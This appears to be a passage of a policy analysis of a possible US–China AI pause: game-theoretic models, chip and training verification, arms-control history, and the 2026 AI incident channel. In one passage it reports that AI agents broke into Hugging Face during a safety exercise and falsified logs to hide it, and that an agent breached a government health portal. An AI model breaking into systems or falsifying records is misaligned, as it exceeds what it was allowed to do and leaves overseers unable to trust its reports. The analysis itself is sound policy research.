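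Shared safety research can make an agreement last longer. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader, the risk during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both governments will then accept a higher cost of monitoring and are less tempted to cheat, so the critical window drops to 5.4 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement still lasts longer if this raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

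Agreements between near equals are harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for any agreement at Gan's monitoring cost, though halving the cost would make one possible at the start. If the two are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the side that cheats ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, the agreement never holds. If it takes 12 months' worth, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

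The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, but the leader's compute grows too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the leader's temptation to cheat ends the agreement at month 12.4, no matter how far behind the follower is.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China sign in 2029, develop AI slowly under a shared ceiling on capability until it reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

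Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how each country would monitor the other's chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records, then move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of chips, and calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

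The plan would also require companies to publish all their AI research. The AI Futures Project argues that this makes inspection easier and gives companies less reason to work on new capabilities, since competitors would share the benefit. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But a hidden project could also read all the published research.

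Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. The two countries would also be nearly equal when the pause began, because they would have raised the ceiling together and published their research. Gan's results for equal countries, in which agreements run out after one or two years, are therefore closer to Plan A than the main example is.

Secret cheating would be slower under Plan A than in Gan's game, because a country could use only the chips it had hidden rather than its whole research programme. The follower in the earlier example had a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. If it hid 1.5 percent of its compute, it would have 3 percent of its usual research compute, since research normally takes half the total. By the square-root rule, its own research would run at 17 percent of its normal speed. It would then need about 24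 months to catch up if it kept learning from the leader's published work at the same rate, and about 69 months if that learning slowed in proportion.

Inspected data centres pose a different danger, because a government could throw out the inspectors and use all the compute in them. Its rival would know at once, but the compute built up during the pause could make the race that followed extremely fast. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder". It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent either side from using the stockpile if the deal fails.

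### How inspectors would check a pause

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether governments will accept an agreement can depend on whether they can check it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things they might want to check, including the details of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of compute in use. Some methods for checking these are much further developed than others.

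Counting chips needs the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors use a unique identifier for each chip and compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If the declared chips should draw 100 megawatts and the site draws 130, the site may have undeclared hardware. Checking that nobody has modified the chips is easy only if manufacturers build them to show signs of tampering.

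Inspectors must also look for undeclared data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and infrared images, equipment suppliers' records, and inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites. These methods work best against large data centres and would be less effective if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, which is becoming easier.

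Counting chips doesn't show whether they are answering customers' questions, which a pause might allow, or training a stronger model, which it would ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would permit continuous inspection of how chips are used and limit how fast they exchange data. During training, chips must keep sharing updates to the model. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per parameter. Answering questions needs far less traffic. But developers already have training methods that compress the updates and share them rarely, so the limit would slow training but might not stop it. The draft treaty leaves better monitoring technology to a future research programme.

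Training records would provide more direct evidence, but companies don't want a foreign government to read their secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way round this:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of the chips.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the records and gives the inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
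3. The inspectors later choose some records at random.
4. A sealed computer on the site repeats those calculations and reports only whether they were what the owner had declared.

Random checks work well against large violations but poorly against small ones. If inspectors check one calculation in a thousand, a country that runs 5,000 forbidden ones has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection, while one that runs only 100 has a 90 percent chance.

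Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1 percent. It would still need guards or cameras to prevent tampering. The design is a working draft and isn't ready for laboratory tests. Some related techniques are further along but still too slow. One method wipes the memory of a rack of chips to remove any stored training progress. Its first test took about a day and left over 100 terabytes untouched.

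Opinions differ on how soon verification could work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a growing field that now has pilot systems. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* warns that the work still gets far too little attention. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments wanted a pause before the equipment was ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily.

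### How far to trust month 18.9

The month in which the agreement fails depends on inputs that Gan chose, and Gan does not present it as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. It is sensitive to the value that governments place on sole strategic control, which Gan sets at 4. The agreement would fail at about month 14 if that value were 5, and at about month 30 if it were 3. Below about 2.7, the agreement would never work, because a government that discovered a breakout would not value control enough to risk a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

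The assumed cost of monitoring is also very high. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each government 0.86, more than the 0.8 Gan assigns to the whole cost of developing frontier AI. Cankaya's target for monitoring is a small fraction of the cost of the hardware. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would be only three weeks, and in a long enough pause the agreement would hold until about month 68. Between equals, if 12 months of progress were decisive, it would hold until about month 55, nearly all of Plan A's pause. The speed of response would then matter more than the cost of monitoring. With the six-month lag, a one-month delay in responding would mean the agreement held until about month 52 instead of month 68.

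The risk figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which gave the 75 percent risk of a full-speed race only as an example and guessed that regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set how much safety research helps.

Greater fear of AI doesn't always make an agreement last longer. The game itself sets the risk at 40 percent in a race and 10 percent in a joint pause. When Gan replaces these with the risk model's 80 and 2.3 percent, a race is at first so dangerous that a government would keep waiting even after it discovered a breakout. Nothing deters cheating until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed race by the leader carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat to restart works from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that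 the agreement fails almost immediately.

Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but real inspectors would. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating. If false alarms occurred once every four years on average, the chance of at least one in the first 18.9 months would be about a third. Governments could investigate each alarm before responding, but an investigation would use up part of the window, and a government that cheated could blame the violation on a technical fault.

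A breakout by the follower may also fail to win the race because, as described earlier, a leader that stops for three years while the follower advances still reaches the top of the scale first. The main result therefore assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it in a cyberattack. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The leader could still finish first by cheating, and Gan's formula implies that the leader's temptation to do so would end the agreement at month 22.8.

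Gan also solves the game for one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew the pause repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating, so the pause could last longer.

### What a cap on compute would change

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but a pause would probably affect how many chips companies buy, and governments could agree to limit those purchases. *The scramble*, an essay on preparing to slow AI development, asks whether an agreement should control only research or also the accumulation of chips.

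In Gan's equations, if compute stopped growing completely, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause. That is more than twice the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement would no longer have a time limit. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the catch-up time would stay above the critical window until about month 41, which is long enough for Gan's 36-month pause but not for the five years of Plan A.

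A cap on chips would not stop algorithms from improving. Suppose published research and work on running existing models with less compute kept making algorithms three times as efficient each year. If a secret programme could substitute those improvements for extra compute, its effective compute would double every seven to eight months even without new chips. The agreement would then fail at about month 25. Astral Codex Ten predicts that progress in chips and algorithms will eventually put dangerous AI within reach of an ordinary university's computers, when neither country could be sure that the other wasn't building it.

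Governments could check a cap on new chips at the few factories that make them, which is simpler than checking what every chip is doing. The cap would also leave less compute for a race if the agreement collapsed. However, customers and safety researchers would have fewer chips, and hidden chips would matter more. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside the data centres of Plan A, but it could give a country a real advantage if both sides had stopped building.

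## What arms control and US–China talks show

The bargaining models give conflicting results on whether a narrow or a wide gap favours a deal, so it helps to look at how great powers have bargained over battleships and nuclear weapons. One reading of that history is that rivals negotiate seriously only when they are nearly equal, because otherwise one side expects to win. If so, the United States would have to lose most of its lead before it could agree on a pause with China.

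### Four cases from before AI

| Case | Gap at the time | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan's navy well behind the American and British ones | Battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | Held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly on the atomic bomb | International control of nuclear plants, then American disarmament | No deal |
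| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | About seven American nuclear warheads for each Soviet one | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Still in force, but testing moved underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity | A freeze on missile launchers and limits on missile defences | Launchers stopped multiplying, but warheads did not |

In a 1922 naval treaty, Japan agreed to limit its tonnage to 60 percent of the American level. It had wanted 70 percent, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. In return, the United States promised not to build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines. Japan also had reason to fear a race, since American shipyards could build far more than its own and the gap might have grown without the treaty.

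In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It was already developing its own bomb with the help of stolen American designs, and it tested one in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

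By 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. They had nearly gone to war over Cuba the previous October. They tried to ban all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The treaty they signed therefore covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

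Whether the United States and the Soviet Union were level in 1972 depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. SALT I, the agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States 1,710, but the United States had about twice as many long-range warheads. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both sides added more.

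Two of the three deals were between unequal powers, so rivals can negotiate without being near parity. Parity might still make a deal more likely, but four cases are too few to show it. Three of the four cases, including the one failure, involved unequal powers. Even if the gap made no difference, there was a three in four chance that the failure would be one of those three.

The claim would fit all four cases if the gap were measured differently. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States in 1963 but enough to destroy many American cities, which could count as parity. Three fifths of the American tonnage would also have to count as close. Even then, a fit that good would occur by chance one time in four.

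Other explanations fit these cases just as well. One is that some limits were easier to verify than others. Rivals could watch battleships under construction, detect nuclear tests from abroad and count missile silos by satellite, whereas the Baruch Plan needed inspectors inside the other country. The deals also had their own causes, such as the cost of battleships for the 1922 naval treaty and the Cuban missile crisis for the 1963 test ban.

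These are also famous cases, and nobody has a list of the negotiations that rivals never began. Parity alone is not enough for a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of warheads when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in 1986. The two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but left without an agreement because they could not settle their dispute over American missile defences.

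### When inspection helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control deals are rare because inspection can be risky. Two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if both built fewer weapons. But each would need to see enough of the other's forces to be sure that it wasn't cheating, and a country that shows that much may make itself easier to attack.

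A deal is possible only if

openness needed to detect cheating ≤ openness a country can safely allow

Suppose inspectors must see 60 percent of a country's weapons sites to deter cheating, but a rival that knew where more than 40 percent were could destroy the country's forces in a surprise attack. No inspection scheme can then both deter cheating and keep those forces safe. A deal becomes possible if better technology lets inspectors deter cheating by seeing only 30 percent of the sites, or if the country protects its weapons so well that it can safely reveal 70 percent.

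Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, the access that inspectors needed to rule out hidden weapons could also have helped the United States find Saddam Hussein and the forces that protected him.

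The theory suggests that parity and arms control might also go together because inspection is less dangerous between equals. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, and foreign inspectors would have mapped industries the United States would want to attack. By 1972 it had enough missiles for some to survive an attack, so it lost little by letting the United States count them by satellite. Equals may therefore sign more agreements even if they gain no more from stopping the race than unequal rivals would.

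The theory applies only partly to data centres. A site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide from satellites, so inspections would not give away its location. But inspectors could learn which halls hold the best chips and which cooling or power equipment would be hardest to replace. This risk is greater for the country with fewer sites. If China pooled its chips in one national project, as the AI Futures Project once assumed it would, inspectors could learn from a few visits how to cripple most of its research.

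An AI programme can lose much of its lead if a rival learns how it works, whereas a missile loses little value if a rival learns how many there are. In the example with a six-month lag, if leaks from inspections doubled the rate of diffusion, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. The leader therefore has more to fear from theft, while the follower may have more to fear from attack. Checks that reveal only whether a declared calculation is genuine could reduce the risk of theft, but they would do little to hide the building where it runs from an attacker.

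The worst conflict would be over undeclared sites. To rule out a secret programme, inspectors might have to enter military bases and intelligence agencies, which have good reasons for secrecy even if they contain no forbidden training run. If a treaty exempted these sites, a country could cheat there. A cap on new chips would expose fewer secrets, though China would still have to admit inspectors to its chip factories.

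### The talks of 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides did not meet again for a second round before Biden left office.

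On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy. This was the first time the two leaders had agreed on any limit to the use of AI, but their statement included no inspections and didn't restrict AI development.

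### The incident channel of September 2026

By 2026 governments had real accidents to discuss. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both as incidents that Washington and Beijing might need to tell each other about.

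American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the summit that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI security incidents. The two governments then announced the results in separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

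| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, not a term for systems that surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

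The statements omit most of the details the channel needs to work. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the White House document does not specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents they must report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, adds that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

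Governments also need to hear about an incident before they can report it. 李 and 赫德林 point out in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* that no American federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Several states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, says both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents at home and then agree when to tell the other side.

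The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban crisis, when the gap in warheads was still about seven to one. They didn't have to limit any weapons to do so. The leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to reassure each other about what their forces were doing. A government can often check such a message about ships or aircraft. A claim that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent is harder to check, and a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim.

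### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed more detailed aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides should define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and settle what happens if one of them fails to report.

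Trump and Xi met for an hour at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. Taken literally, the agreement he described goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement.

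China's account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, or how anyone would check compliance.

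The AI dialogue was to follow on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in UDN. Neither government is known to have published a result by early December. The known outcome of the November diplomacy is therefore the presidents' understanding about military decisions. The two governments are not known to have agreed on how to test models or what counts as an incident.

The United States also tightened its chip controls in November. It took new measures against smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, the loophole that Congress had been trying to close. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that before the new rules, rented data centres were on course to supply nearly a third of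 China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent.

If the United States cut off both completely and China replaced none of it, China would have about 60 percent of the compute it had expected. Under the square-root rule, its own research would slow by a little over a fifth. In the simple example, that would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 13 and a half. Enforcement will probably be imperfect, so the real effect should be smaller.

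China's commerce ministry said the rules violated the understandings between the two presidents, but on 24 November it extended a pause in its own export restrictions on gallium and other critical minerals. The two governments can evidently keep talking about AI accidents during a dispute over AI chips.

### Whether to build a lead, stop or slow down

Anthropic wants the United States to build a larger lead before negotiating. Its 2028 paper argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. When rivals are close behind, companies are tempted to skip precautions and governments are reluctant to regulate. The paper adds that Chinese companies have weaker safety practices. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When tested with one common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model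 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best historical support for this view, because Japan accepted a smaller navy from a rival that could outbuild it. But the United States also made concessions, scrapping ships and leaving its Pacific bases weaker. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead prefers to make none. China might also expect worse terms later and act before the American lead grew. The Geneva talks achieved little even though that lead was then more than a year, but one meeting under a different president is weak evidence either way.

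Goldstein and Salib favour a truce if the two countries are nearly level, though they don't claim that the United States is bound to lose its lead. They address the objection that a lead becomes more valuable as it grows. For example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, while AI that is 10 percent better might bring an extra 20 percent. The first five points of lead would then be worth 5 percent of world output and the next five 15 percent. They reply that two equal rivals have little to gain from a small lead, and that neither can get very far by racing because each can match the other's investment.

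The same numbers imply that a truce is harder to reach once a gap has opened. A leader that is 5 percent ahead would gain three times as much from the next five points as it did from the first five. If its gain is the follower's loss, the follower has just as strong a reason to catch up. Chinese models are months behind, so the argument for a truce between equals may not apply to the two countries today. It would apply better if both governments thought the lag was too short to matter or expected it to disappear.

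Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A slower pace is compatible with the company's wish for a larger lead if the lead is meant to give American companies time to be careful. Slowing down together would also reduce the pressure on any one company to release a model early.

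American companies might slow down before China agrees to anything, leaving the United States less time to pause later if the talks fail. But outside evaluators might help with the talks if Chinese officials come to trust their reports.

The Trump administration wants to discuss accidents without slowing AI development. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration's strongest argument is that nobody can yet verify a Chinese pause, while an incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding without reducing the American lead. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks.

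But American leadership did not prevent the accidents of 2026, which involved American models. The two governments can use a hotline to explain an accident to each other, but it can't make one less likely. If the danger is greatest just before AI surpasses human scientists, as in Gan's risk model, a leader that refuses to slow down even then gets no safety from being ahead.

Beijing says it wants AI to remain under human control and opposes American export controls. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 4 December that creating a "technological iron curtain" was unpopular, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Yuyuan Tantian also wants other countries to have a say in AI governance. China's complaint is reasonable, because an agreement that limited both countries' research while the United States kept restricting China's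 chips could make the gap permanent or widen it.

If the United States lifted its export controls first, it would give up its main bargaining tool before anyone could check Chinese data centres. The Soviet Union wanted a similar order for nuclear weapons, with American bombs destroyed before international control began. The governments could relax the export controls in stages as inspections started to work. China has itself proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data, so it doesn't oppose such controls in principle.

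### What brought the two governments to the table

The dates don't suggest that a narrowing gap caused the talks. The Geneva meeting took place when the lag was longest, at about 14 months. Most of that lag had disappeared by early 2025, but the incident channel came about 20 months later. Governments might react slowly, or respond to impressions more than to measurements. Huxiu, for instance, treats the Stanford finding of a 2.7 percent gap as evidence that China has almost caught up.

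Experts on the talks disagree about how a small gap affects cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. His view is nearly the opposite of the claim that rivals negotiate near parity, but it is consistent with Chan's view that American confidence in a lead makes talks easier.

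The accidents better explain what the talks covered. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups other than governments, and they then agreed on a channel for incidents. Huxiu suggests another cause. CNN reported on 18 September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship that spring because an AI chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. A senior analyst spotted the error after aircraft had taken off. American and Chinese negotiators met two days after the report, but neither government has linked the two events. The report probably came too late to prompt the talks, although American officials could have known about the mistake for months.

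Ordinary diplomacy explains the timing of the AI dialogue, because leaders who meet often need something to announce. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the dialogue part of the eighth round of trade talks. The Washington summit also produced a $30 billion tariff arrangement and an extension of the trade truce. Earlier AI talks came out of summits too, with the Geneva talks following one and the nuclear statement coming from another. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet a fourth time in December.

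Most likely, the summits determined when the governments acted, and the accidents helped determine what they discussed. An end to the summits would test this. If officials kept using the channel and, during a trade dispute, went on to define what counts as an incident, the danger itself would probably be keeping them in talks.

None of these agreements shows at what gap the two countries would accept a pause. They don't require either side to give up chips, admit inspectors or delay a model, so they could suit both governments at almost any gap. The naval treaty was a harder test because it made countries scrap ships. A comparable test in AI would be an agreement to cap chip purchases or let foreign inspectors into data centres. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.
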